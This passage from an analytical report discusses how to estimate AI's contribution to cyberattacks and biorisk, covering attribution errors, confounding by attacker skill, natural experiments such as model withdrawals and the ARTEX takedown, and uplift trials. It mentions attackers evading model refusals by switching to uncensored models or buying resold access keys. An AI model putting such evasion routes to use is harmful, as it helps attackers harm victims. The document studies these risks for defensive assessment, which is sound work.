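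Self-driving cars are a good illustration because the data are unusually complete. US reports of crashes involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the distance the cars drove rose from roughly 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4.

The framework has four categories, depending on which way the two trends go:

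| | Harm per opportunity rises | Harm per opportunity falls |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities increase | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Opportunities decrease | Concentrating | Receding |

Self-driving cars are in the "mitigating" category, even though total crashes rose. To show how certain this classification is, Mengesha and colleagues repeatedly drew each of the four estimates at random from its plausible range. After adjusting for uncertainty about the direction of each trend, they gave "mitigating" a probability of 91%.

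They also prefer direct measurements, then estimates from several partial sources, then expert judgement. If the experts cannot agree, or their plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, the analyst calls the question unclassifiable instead of giving an answer. This keeps people from assuming there was no harm because data is missing.

#### Attacks on financial firms

Mengesha and colleagues tried the framework on AI-enabled cyberattacks against financial firms with at least 1,000 employees, comparing the year to October 2024 with the year to October 2025. In Verizon's data, breaches at such firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Verizon did not know the size of the firms in most of the sector's breaches, so the fall among large firms may only reflect who supplied the data.

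The number of attacks was even harder to establish. Of the incidents recorded at large firms, 87% were breaches in the first year and 96% in the second. Large firms probably deal with failed attacks themselves, so those attacks never reach Verizon and the percentages overstate how often attacks succeed. The public databases had too few matching cases to be much help. The AI Incident Database had one in the first year and two in the second, and the OECD monitor had three and four. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that neither trend could be classified, so they abstained.

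This was the right decision, but even perfect data would not have shown how much AI contributed. Since no source recorded which breaches involved AI, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks on the sector involved it, which left no attacks without AI for comparison. The framework would therefore have given P1 for each year but not P0. A rise in P1 from 10% to 15% could have meant that AI had become more useful to attackers, or that the firms had become easier to break into with any tool.

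The framework works best when a source's errors stay the same from year to year, because they then cancel out in comparisons between years. If a database records 5% of attacks in both years, a doubling in its count means that attacks doubled. For AI-assisted attacks, the share recorded probably hasn't stayed constant, since investigators have only recently started looking for AI use. The FBI's annual report on internet crime had no section on AI until the edition covering 2025.

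### When investigators get AI use wrong

Attackers rarely say they used AI, and a finished email or program may show no sign of it. Cisco Talos researchers could read some attackers' AI chat logs only because the attackers had exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

In the break-in example, 60 of the 90 successful attacks used AI. If investigators recognise AI use in only 30 of those, pc appears to be one third instead of two thirds. With the risk ratio of 3, the population attributable fraction appears to be 1/3 × 2/3, or 22%, instead of 44%.

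This assumes the analyst knows the risk ratio from another source, such as a trial. If the analyst calculates it from the same records, the unrecognised cases distort it too, because they raise the success rate of the attempts supposedly made without AI.

| AI use that investigators recognise | Success rate "with AI" | Success rate "without AI" | Apparent risk ratio | Apparent population attributable fraction |
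|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 60/400 = 15% | 30/600 = 5% | 3 | 44% |
| Half, in successes and failures alike | 30/200 = 15% | 60/800 = 7.5% | 2 | 17% |
| All of it in successes, half in failures | 60/230 = 26% | 30/770 = 3.9% | 6.7 | 57% |

The last row may be the most realistic pattern, because companies investigate a break-in more thoroughly than an attempt that their defences blocked. Failing to recognise some AI use can therefore make AI look more important than it is, so an analyst should not assume that an estimate is cautious just because some AI use was missed.

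#### Seeing AI where there was none

Half of the entries on Miessler's list are graded "strong" or "suspected", and some of these may not have involved AI. A program with tidy, AI-style comments might have come from a language model, but its author might also have a tidy style or have copied code that someone else wrote with AI. Fluent writing in a suspicious email is no better as a sign of AI use.

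If investigators recognised all 60 AI-assisted break-ins but also mislabelled 15 of the other 30 as AI-assisted, pc would appear to be 83%. With a risk ratio of 3, the population attributable fraction would appear to be 56% instead of 44%.

Misreading a statistic can also cause this error. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, with or without AI. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), said these breaches happened "in an AI world". ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, then applied the phrase "AI assisted" to the 31% in the full headline of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026). The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* likewise credits AI with helping hackers in 31% of recent breaches. Anyone who used that figure as pc,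 with a risk ratio of 3, would conclude that AI accounted for 21% of all breaches, even though the 31% contains no information about AI use.

The FBI's figures on investment fraud show how far apart an undercount and an overcount can be. Of about 73,000 complaints in 2025, roughly 4,400 (6%) mentioned AI. Mengesha and colleagues think the real share is probably higher, because about 62,000 of the complaints (85%) concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. But counting every scam of that type would include many that used no AI. With a risk ratio of 3, the population attributable fraction would be 4% if AI was used in 6% of cases and 57% if it was used in 85%.

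#### Correcting for both errors

If analysts know how often investigators make each mistake, they can correct for it. Let s be the share of AI-assisted successes that investigators recognise, and f the share of other successes that they wrongly label as AI-assisted. Then:

Share labelled AI-assisted = pc × s + (1 − pc) × f

pc = (share labelled − f) / (s − f)

Suppose investigators recognise half of the 60 AI-assisted break-ins and wrongly label a fifth of the other 30 as AI-assisted. They then give that label to 30 + 6 = 36 of the 90, or 40%. The formula gives (0.40 − 0.20)/(0.50 − 0.20), or 67%, which is the true value of pc.

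The correction is very sensitive to s and f. If the analyst thought that investigators recognised 60% of AI use instead of 50%, the corrected pc would be 50%. At 40%, it would be 100%. To estimate s and f, researchers could give investigators the ordinary evidence from attacks where it is already known whether AI was used, and see how often they judge correctly. Chat logs and AI companies' records could confirm that AI was used in some attacks. Attacks known not to have used AI are harder to find, but for generative AI, researchers could use attacks from before late 2022, as long as the investigators could not tell how old they were.

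### What an incident report would need to contain

Most published reports describe what the AI did and leave out much of what an analyst needs to estimate P0. Miessler's list can name the model in only 119 of its 289 entries. A more useful report would include the following:

| Field | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| Type of attack, type of target and dates | Which attacks are similar enough to compare |
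| Outcome, including failures and how far the attackers got | Success rates, overall and at each step |
| Whether the attackers used AI: yes, no or not established | p and pc |
| Evidence for that answer | How often investigators are wrong |
| Model used, and how the attackers got access to it | The effect of removing one model, and the scope for substitution |
| What the AI did at each step, including its mistakes | Where AI helped or hindered |
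| The attackers' skill, numbers and earlier operations | What they could have done without AI |
| Other tools, passwords and access they already had | Whether they had another way in |
| Time taken by each step | How much sooner the attack happened because of AI |
| The victim's defences, including any AI | Whether the target was easy to attack anyway |
| Losses, in a stated unit | Severity |
| How the attack came to light | Which kinds of attack are missing from the record |
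| A shared reference number for each attack | Duplicates across sources |

"Not established" has to be a separate answer from "no". If investigators enter "no" whenever they find no sign of AI, the attacks recorded as made without AI will include many that used it, as in the second row of the earlier table on recognition. Investigators would also have to fill in the same fields for attacks that didn't involve AI. Those attacks are the least likely to appear in an AI company's report or an AI incident database, but without them, the success rate of attackers who used AI can't be compared with an observed rate for attackers who didn't.

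## Separating the effect of AI from the skill of those who use it

In the break-in example, attackers with AI succeeded three times as often as attackers without it. AI may not explain the whole difference, because the attackers who used it may already have been better hackers. This problem is called confounding, and it occurs when something other than AI affects both whether attackers use AI and whether they succeed.

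Resources can confound the comparison, just as skill can. A group with money can pay for a leading AI model, but also for stolen passwords and experienced staff. The choice of target can also bias the result, in either direction. Criminals who use AI to scan the whole internet will mostly find badly defended companies, which they could also have broken into by hand. Spies, however, may use AI only on networks they have failed to break into without it.

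Comparing attacks with and without AI can also mislead if it ignores when they happened. Suppose AI has no effect, but all attackers succeed 6% of the time in the first half of the year and 12% in the second, because a flaw in widely used software comes to light in July. If attackers use AI in 100 of 500 attempts in the first half and 300 of 500 in the second, AI-assisted attempts succeed 10.5% of the time over the year and the others 8%. AI appears to help only because attackers use it more when all attacks are more likely to succeed. In Verizon's data, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, the share of breaches that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31% in a year. Attackers' use of AI was also growing, but that alone doesn't show that AI caused the rise.

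### Correcting the break-in example

Suppose that investigators know how skilled the attackers were in each of the 1,000 attempts.

| | With AI | Without AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 52/250 = 20.8% | 16/100 = 16% | 1.3 |
| Novices | 8/150 = 5.3% | 14/500 = 2.8% | 1.9 |
| All | 60/400 = 15% | 30/600 = 5% | 3 |

The overall risk ratio is higher than the ratio for either group. Skilled attackers made 62.5% of the attempts with AI but only 17% of those without it, so the bottom row largely compares skilled attackers with novices.

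To correct for this, the analyst calculates how many times the AI users would have succeeded if they had the same success rates as similar attackers without AI. The 250 skilled attempts would have produced 250 × 0.16 = 40 successes, and the 150 novice attempts 150 × 0.028 = 4.2. The total is 44.2, so AI accounts for 15.8 of the 60 actual successes. Its share of all 90 successes falls from 44% to about 18%. Among the AI-assisted successes, the attributable fraction and the minimum probability of necessity for an average victim both fall from 67% to 26%.

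The corrected estimate is also less certain because it depends heavily on only 100 attempts by skilled attackers without AI. If the 1,000 attempts are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −12% to 39%, so the data are compatible with AI having had no effect. With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, the interval would be about 9% to 25%.

Correcting for more factors makes this problem worse. Two levels of skill, two of resources, three types of target and four quarters of the year make 48 combinations, but there were only 30 successes without AI across all of them. Analysts usually then use a regression model, which fills the gaps with assumptions, for example that money helps novices and experts in the same proportion. The accuracy of the result depends on those assumptions.

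#### Measuring skill when attackers have AI

Analysts should judge an attacker's skill by what the attacker could do before using AI. Otherwise, they may mistake AI's contribution for the attacker's own ability. Guru and colleagues found that technical sophistication and a broad range of techniques no longer reliably show how much risk an attacker poses, and AI can supply both.

Suppose that investigators mistook 50 of the 150 novice attempts with AI, including four of the eight successes, for skilled attempts because they looked professional. The expected number of successes without AI would then be 300 × 0.16 + 100 × 0.028 = 50.8, and AI's share would fall from 18% to 10%. Adjusting for skill would have removed part of the effect that the study was meant to measure. Operations, forum posts and code from before the attackers had AI are better evidence of skill, though a newcomer may have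 left none.

### How skill changes what AI adds

Skill can also change the size of AI's effect. AI may do more for some attackers than for others, so this variation isn't a distortion to remove.

Which group gains more depends on the measure. In the example, AI nearly doubles the novices' chance of success and raises the skilled attackers' chance by 30%. In absolute terms, though, the novices gain 2.5 percentage points and the skilled attackers gain 4.8, and skilled attackers account for 12 of the 15.8 extra successes. The ratio might be useful for judging who will become dangerous, but estimating the number of victims requires the percentage-point difference.

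The effect also depends on who takes up AI. If the attackers behind the 600 attempts without AI started using it, and did as well with it as existing AI users of the same skill, their successes would rise from 30 to about 47. The risk ratio would be 1.6, higher than the 1.4 for attackers who already use AI, because a larger share of the new users would be novices.

#### The Talos prompt logs

The best recent evidence on skill comes from Talos, Cisco's security research group. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that attackers left on machines running AI tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Novices built malicious programs, but the programs did little and the novices had trouble improving them. Skilled attackers got the models to produce sophisticated work. Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines how much AI adds.

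This is a good reason to expect both confounding and a varying effect, but the logs are not enough to measure either. Like Anthropic's banned accounts, they include no attackers without AI, so they provide little evidence about P0. In the break-in example, skilled attackers succeed almost six times as often as novices when neither group has AI, and almost four times as often when both do. Someone who saw only the AI users would notice a large gap but could easily miss that AI had narrowed it.

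Since the logs come only from attackers who exposed them by mistake, they also probably underrepresent careful attackers, who may use AI differently.

One case shows how a novice can do harm despite a low success rate. According to Axios, a hacker whom Talos judged to be a novice-to-intermediate developer used AI to turn public information about a software flaw into an automated system for stealing passwords. The hacker scanned 9,180 machines and took data from 54 systems, or 0.6% of that number. AI may have mattered here mainly by reducing the effort needed to make thousands of attempts.

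McArdle, of the security company Trend Micro, puts more weight on the help that novices get, arguing in ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports* that AI helps every attacker reach the next level faster. Talos's findings don't rule this out, because a novice may move up a level and still be far behind an expert.

### Natural experiments

A randomised trial avoids confounding by assigning access to AI at random, but nobody can run one on real criminals. Analysts can instead look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes attackers' access to AI for reasons unrelated to their skill. There are two common ways to analyse a natural experiment.

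In an interrupted time series, the analyst tracks a single count, such as break-ins per week, before and after an event. The analyst extends the earlier trend past the event and treats the gap between this projection and the actual count as the event's effect, so the estimate depends on the projection. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) handled 89 "nationally significant" incidents in one year and 204 in the next, which ended in August 2025. If the following year's total were 300, it would be 47% above a flat projection of 204 but 36% below a projection that assumed the same percentage growth again. The rate actually held roughly steady at about four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). The flat projection would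 therefore have been more accurate, but nobody could have known that in August 2025.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group that the event did not affect. Suppose a company withdraws a model. Criminal groups that relied on it made 50 break-ins in the month before and 40 in the month after, while other groups went from 100 to 110. If break-ins by the first set of groups would also have risen by 10% without the withdrawal, they would have reached 55, so the withdrawal prevented 15. A before-and-after comparison would have given 10. The method assumes that both sets of groups would have followed the same trend if the model had stayed available. Analysts can check whether the trends matched in earlier months. A match makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it.

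#### Model releases

An analyst could compare attacks before and after the release of a powerful model, preferably separating the kinds of attack that the model makes much easier from those that it doesn't. Releases are frequent, which helps. But attackers adopt a new model gradually, so there may be no sudden change, and defenders usually get the model at the same time.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the US and the UK, warned that leading AI models could transform cyberattacks within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had since issued security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The new models may have added little to what attackers could do, or they may have added a lot while the fixes prevented most of the extra attacks.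 A count of attacks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Attackers also had the previous models to fall back on, so a before-and-after comparison would show only what the new model added.

#### Account bans

AI companies ban users they catch preparing attacks. An analyst could take banned users and users whose behaviour was almost suspicious enough for a ban, and compare how many in each group went on to attack anyone. Comparing each banned user's activity before and after the ban would be less reliable, because companies tend to notice users during unusually active periods, and many would have slowed down without a ban.

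If banned users move to another service, the company's records will show their activity falling to zero even if they carry on as before. Moving is often easy. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes brokers who sell access keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, and Biasini describes an attacker who gave up on a model that refused to help and finished the task with an uncensored version. To measure the effect of a ban, investigators would have to follow people across services, for instance through the servers they use or their forum names.

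#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. It restored access on 1 July. The order was sudden and unrelated to how well any particular attacker was doing, so the suspension could serve as a natural experiment. An analyst could compare attacks during the 19-day suspension with attacks before and after it, or compare groups that had used the models with groups that had not.

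Almost everything else about the episode makes it uninformative. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only that week, so there is hardly any earlier use to compare with the period after the withdrawal. The model already passed sensitive hacking requests to an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, according to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026), so attackers who had not got round that safeguard would have lost little. Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, was for approved defenders, so the withdrawal may have hurt them more than the attackers.

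The period afterwards was also different. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back with a new filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) notes that some US organisations had regained Mythos 5 before other users.

Other models could substitute for the two that were withdrawn. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) noted that the company's other models remained available. Anthropic had also reviewed a demonstration of the technique that it believed had worried the government, and found that other public models could discover the same flaws. If attacks stayed level during the withdrawal, that would suggest only that the two models added little to what attackers could do with the remaining ones.

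Nineteen days was too short to detect a moderate effect anyway. At four nationally significant incidents a week, the UK would expect about 11 in that time, and chance alone typically moves such a count by about three. A fall of a fifth would be about two incidents, which is within that normal variation.

#### The removal of ARTEX

ARTEX is a program that connects to commercial AI models and uses them to automatically find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. Its developer released it in July 2026 as a tool for testing security, and attackers soon began using it. On 8 October the developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub.

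Researchers then counted the ARTEX consoles, or control pages, that anyone could reach on the internet. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) gives a total of 8,427 between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal.

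These figures show that the removal did not stop ARTEX from spreading, but not that it made ARTEX spread faster, because use was already growing. The other 831 consoles had appeared by 8 October, most of them presumably in September and early October. That would fit with the number of new consoles doubling every week and reaching about 400 in the last week before the removal. If the rate had then stayed at 400 a week, about 2,700 more would have appeared by 24 November, and the removal would seem to have added nearly 5,000. If the rate had doubled twice more before levelling off, about 9,900 would have appeared, and the removal would seem to have prevented more than 2,000.

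Other things changed at the same time. An English translation appeared on GitHub on the day the original disappeared, and many consoles belong to researchers and security testers, whose interest probably grew with the publicity. The count is also based on internet addresses, so a console that moves to a new address is counted again. *ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) found 1,465 machines running exposed consoles in early November, while The Hacker News reports about 4,200 online in the last week of November's data. Growth may explain part of that gap. A count over a whole week also includes short-lived consoles that a single-day count would miss, and half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less.

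Similar programs, such as PentAGI and Cairn, could serve as a comparison group. If their use also jumped in October, general demand for such tools would explain some of ARTEX's growth. But these programs are also substitutes for ARTEX. If the removal had worked, ARTEX users would have moved to them, and a difference-in-differences estimate would have counted the move twice, as a fall for ARTEX and as a rise for its rivals.

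Because copies of ARTEX remained easy to get, the episode tested the effect of removing it from one website and did not show what attackers would have done without the program.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Its post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026), concerns programs like ARTEX, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's judgement that none of the weaknesses were "new or novel" and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But the agency also said the tools provided "an uplift in capability", because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

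The two judgements are consistent once the period is stated. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that AI can find in minutes. For such a key, P0 may be high over ten years but close to zero over a month.

As with other counts of AI-assisted attacks, part of the rise may reflect better detection, since the NCSC finds the tools noisy and easy to spot. Some of these attackers would have done the same work by hand a year earlier. If attacks without AI fell over the same months by as much as AI-assisted attacks rose, attackers were mostly switching to AI tools.

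#### The European Commission

One of the attacks hit the European Commission, which detected the first signs on 22 October. The attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days, according to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026). The Commission confirmed that the attackers had used AI but did not name the tool. An EU official told Politico that the EU's cybersecurity service had identified it as ARTEX, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026).

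The exposure is therefore fairly well established, but P0 is not. The Commission had disclosed two other breaches in 2026, in January and March, before ARTEX existed, so attackers could get into its systems without ARTEX, and a third breach that year would not have been surprising. But two breaches are too few for a dependable rate, and they came through different systems. They are evidence that someone would have breached the Commission somehow, but much weaker evidence that these attackers would have reached its personnel systems in October.

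It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed to the attack's severity. The Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so part of the disruption came from its own response, and it might have done the same after a manual intrusion. But the FBI had warned that some attackers using ARTEX went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that speed gives defenders more reason to shut systems down. The investigation was still open in November. Its most useful findings would be how the attackers got in and whether ordinary scanning tools would have found the same opening.

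### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Even after an analyst corrects for skill, attackers who use AI will differ from those who don't in some ways the analyst hasn't measured. The analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to account for the whole apparent effect of AI.

Take the corrected break-in example, in which AI accounts for 18% of successes. Suppose that some attackers had bought stolen passwords, which nobody recorded, and that a password triples the chance of success for skilled attackers and novices alike. If 20% of the attackers without AI had one, the result depends on how many of the AI users did:

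| AI users with a stolen password | Successes expected without AI | Corrected risk ratio | AI's share of all 90 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44.2 | 1.36 | 18% |
| 30% | 50.5 | 1.19 | 11% |
| 40% | 56.8 | 1.06 | 4% |
| 50% | 63.1 | 0.95 | −3% |

At 45%, the passwords would explain the whole difference and AI would have had no effect.

Often the analyst has no particular cause in mind. Epidemiologists then use the E-value, which is the least strength that any hidden cause would need if it were linked equally strongly to AI use and to success:

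E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the corrected risk ratio of 1.36, the E-value is about 2.05. A hidden cause that about doubled the chance of success and was about twice as common among the AI users could explain the result away, but a cause weaker in both respects could not. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every AI user has the hidden advantage, which is why the passwords in the table had to be a somewhat stronger cause.

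Whether an E-value of 2.05 is high or low depends on what else might differ between the attackers. Skill is a useful comparison, because it was 3.75 times as common in the attempts with AI and made success without AI 5.7 times as likely. A hidden cause much weaker than skill would therefore be enough to remove the rest of AI's apparent effect, and money or stolen passwords could easily be that strong. If the risk ratio were 10 after correcting for skill, the E-value would be 19.5, and it is hard to think of a cause that strong that an investigator could overlook.

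## What controlled trials say about how much AI helps

Comparisons between real attackers are hard to trust because the attackers choose whether to use AI. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers give AI to a randomly chosen half of the participants, so skill, money and anything else that affects success, measured or not, differ between the two groups only by chance. The success rate with AI then estimates P1, the rate without it estimates P0, and their ratio is free of confounding. Such trials measure uplift, which is how much better people do with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use.

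Luck matters less in larger trials. If researchers randomly split 20 people, eight of them skilled, into two groups of ten, one group will get at least six of the skilled people about 17% of the time. With 200 people, a split that uneven almost never happens.

The tools available to the comparison group determine which counterfactual the trial estimates. If that group can search the internet but cannot use AI, P0 is the success rate without any generative AI. If the group can use a rival company's model, the trial estimates only what one model adds beyond another.

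Trials also usually assign access to AI, and some people with access barely use it. Suppose access raises the success rate from 10% to 14%, but only 80% of people with access use the AI. If access makes no difference to the other 20%, AI raised the users' success rate by 4/0.8, or five percentage points. The five-point estimate is the relevant one when an analyst knows that an attacker used AI.

A study without a proper comparison group can describe how people use AI but cannot give a dependable P0. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed one of the paper's co-authors, an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used AI on security puzzles. They compared the student with 29 people surveyed about an earlier contest that used the same puzzles. Any difference could reflect the student's six years of work with computer systems rather than AI.

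### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) was the largest public trial of AI's effect on novices in a biology laboratory when it appeared in February 2026. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-six of them could use the internet but not AI, and the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Nobody could ask another person for help, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

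The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the best estimate of the attributable fraction is below zero, but the data are compatible with a fraction as high as 62% (1 − 1/2.62).

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. If two more people with AI had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they observed without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result is not evidence that AI made no difference.

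#### Partial progress

The intermediate results favour AI more. 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of people without it, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, at 80% against 63%. But people knew which group they were in when they decided whether to keep attending, so AI may have affected who stayed, which makes the comparison of all 153 people more reliable.

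Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the introductory one into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. These results depend on one another, because the same people took part throughout and had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones. They still suggest that AI helped people get started and get further, even if few reached the end.

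The researchers also fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, so that the results of each task informed the estimates for the others. The model allowed for differences between tasks and between people. For the core tasks, it gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35 and a 78% probability that AI helped. For a typical task of this kind, the ratio was 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. This corresponds to an attributable fraction of 30%, with an upper limit again of about 62%.

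Pooling the results moved the estimate for the core tasks from 0.79 to 1.32 because a count of four against five contains little information, and most of the other results favoured AI. The pooled estimate is probably more reliable, but the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. It also depends on the tasks being similar enough for results on one to inform the estimate for another.

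Records of what people typed help explain why the benefit was modest. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes in a task that involved genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Of the people with AI, 40% never showed it a picture of their work. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, but this comparison was not randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions.

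### Biology at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found very different results, although its 57 novices used models of about the same generation. They worked on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

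The study randomly assigned conditions only to the 47 participants with programming experience. The other ten alternated between working with and without AI, so each could be compared with themselves rather than with different people. But what someone learns from AI on one problem may help them solve the next one without it, which would make AI's effect look smaller.

On one problem set, people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody needed AI to find it. Part of the instructions was also missing, and some models refused to help. If the first explanation is right, AI's effect on that task depended on whether people already had the paper, which a real attacker might also have.

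The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* infers from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The novices' preference for YouTube fits that explanation, since hand skills are easier to learn by watching. But the studies also defined success differently, and answering one hard question correctly is a much smaller achievement than completing three laboratory tasks in eight weeks.

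#### Odds ratios and risk ratios

Zhang and colleagues summarise their result by saying that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, and the review repeats this. The figure is actually an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. When AI turns failures into successes, the number of successes goes up and the number of failures goes down, and both changes raise the odds. The risk ratio reflects only the first:

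Odds ratio = risk ratio × (1 − P0) / (1 − P1)

If P1 is higher than P0, the last part of the formula is greater than 1, so the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio. If AI makes success less likely, the odds ratio is smaller than the risk ratio, which again exaggerates the effect. An analyst who knows P0 can convert one into the other:

Risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − P0 + P0 × odds ratio)

With a P0 of 5%, an odds ratio of 4.16 becomes a risk ratio of 4.16/1.158, or about 3.6. The attributable fraction is therefore 72%; mistakenly using the odds ratio in the formula would give 76%. The confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from about 2.4 to 5.3, so its lower end slightly overlaps the upper end of the laboratory trial's interval.

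The error is small because success was uncommon, as in the break-in example. If AI had raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would be 4 but the risk ratio would be only 1.6.

### Trials of written plans

Researchers cannot let volunteers carry out a biological attack, so several trials have asked them to plan one on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares these with small laboratory trials and other uplift studies. The earlier studies include those by the research organisation RAND, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, and Romero-Severson and colleagues.

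| Trial | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | At most a mild benefit, not significant after correction |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | No significant benefit |
| Anthropic, 2025, in a laboratory | 8 people | No evidence of a benefit |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues, 2025, in a laboratory | 10 people | AI group tended to do better |
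| Anthropic, 2025, with Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 8–10 people per group | Uplift ratios of 2.53 and 1.70 |

Most of these trials were too small to rule out a large effect. In a trial with four people in each group, three might succeed with AI and none without it, but all three successes would fall in the same group one time in seven even if AI made no difference. The older trials also used much weaker models, such as those available to RAND in the summer of 2023.

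Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial, in which 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased AI model, and others used only public tools such as internet search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. In biology, the trial found no "material uplift". To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the grading scale, both for people who wrote a plan with AI from the start and for people who revised an existing plan with it. Only the radiological plans met this threshold, and they no longer did in a repeat test after the developers added safeguards.

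In the revision part, one group wrote plans without AI on the first day and improved them with AI on the second. Nobody had a second day without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

Grades are also hard to convert into P1 and P0. If AI raises a plan's average grade from 4 to 5 out of 10, its chance of working might rise from 1% to 1.1%, or to 5%. The graders did estimate the chance of success directly, but nobody could check their estimates against what would have happened.

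### Penetration testers

Trials of hacking can come closer to the real activity, because researchers can build a network for people to attack. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 people to carry out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network and report its weaknesses. They paired them mainly by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair access to AI. Pairing guards against the large differences in skill between the groups that chance can produce in a small trial. Everyone had eight hours and an identical copy of the network. Those with AI used Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a newer model than those in the two biology studies.

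All 40 people broke into the part of the network that was reachable from outside. Thirteen of the 20 with AI went on to find weaknesses in the internal network, compared with three of the 20 without it. P1 is therefore 65% and P0 is 15%, which gives a risk ratio of 4.3 and an attributable fraction of 77%. The odds ratio is 10.5, and mistaking it for the risk ratio would raise the attributable fraction to 90%.

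With only 40 people, the size of the effect is uncertain. An analysis that ignores the pairing gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 13 for the risk ratio, or 31% to 92% for the attributable fraction. The person with AI also reported more weaknesses in 18 of the 20 pairs. The averages were 15.3 with AI and 5.6 without, although the highest score went to someone working without AI.

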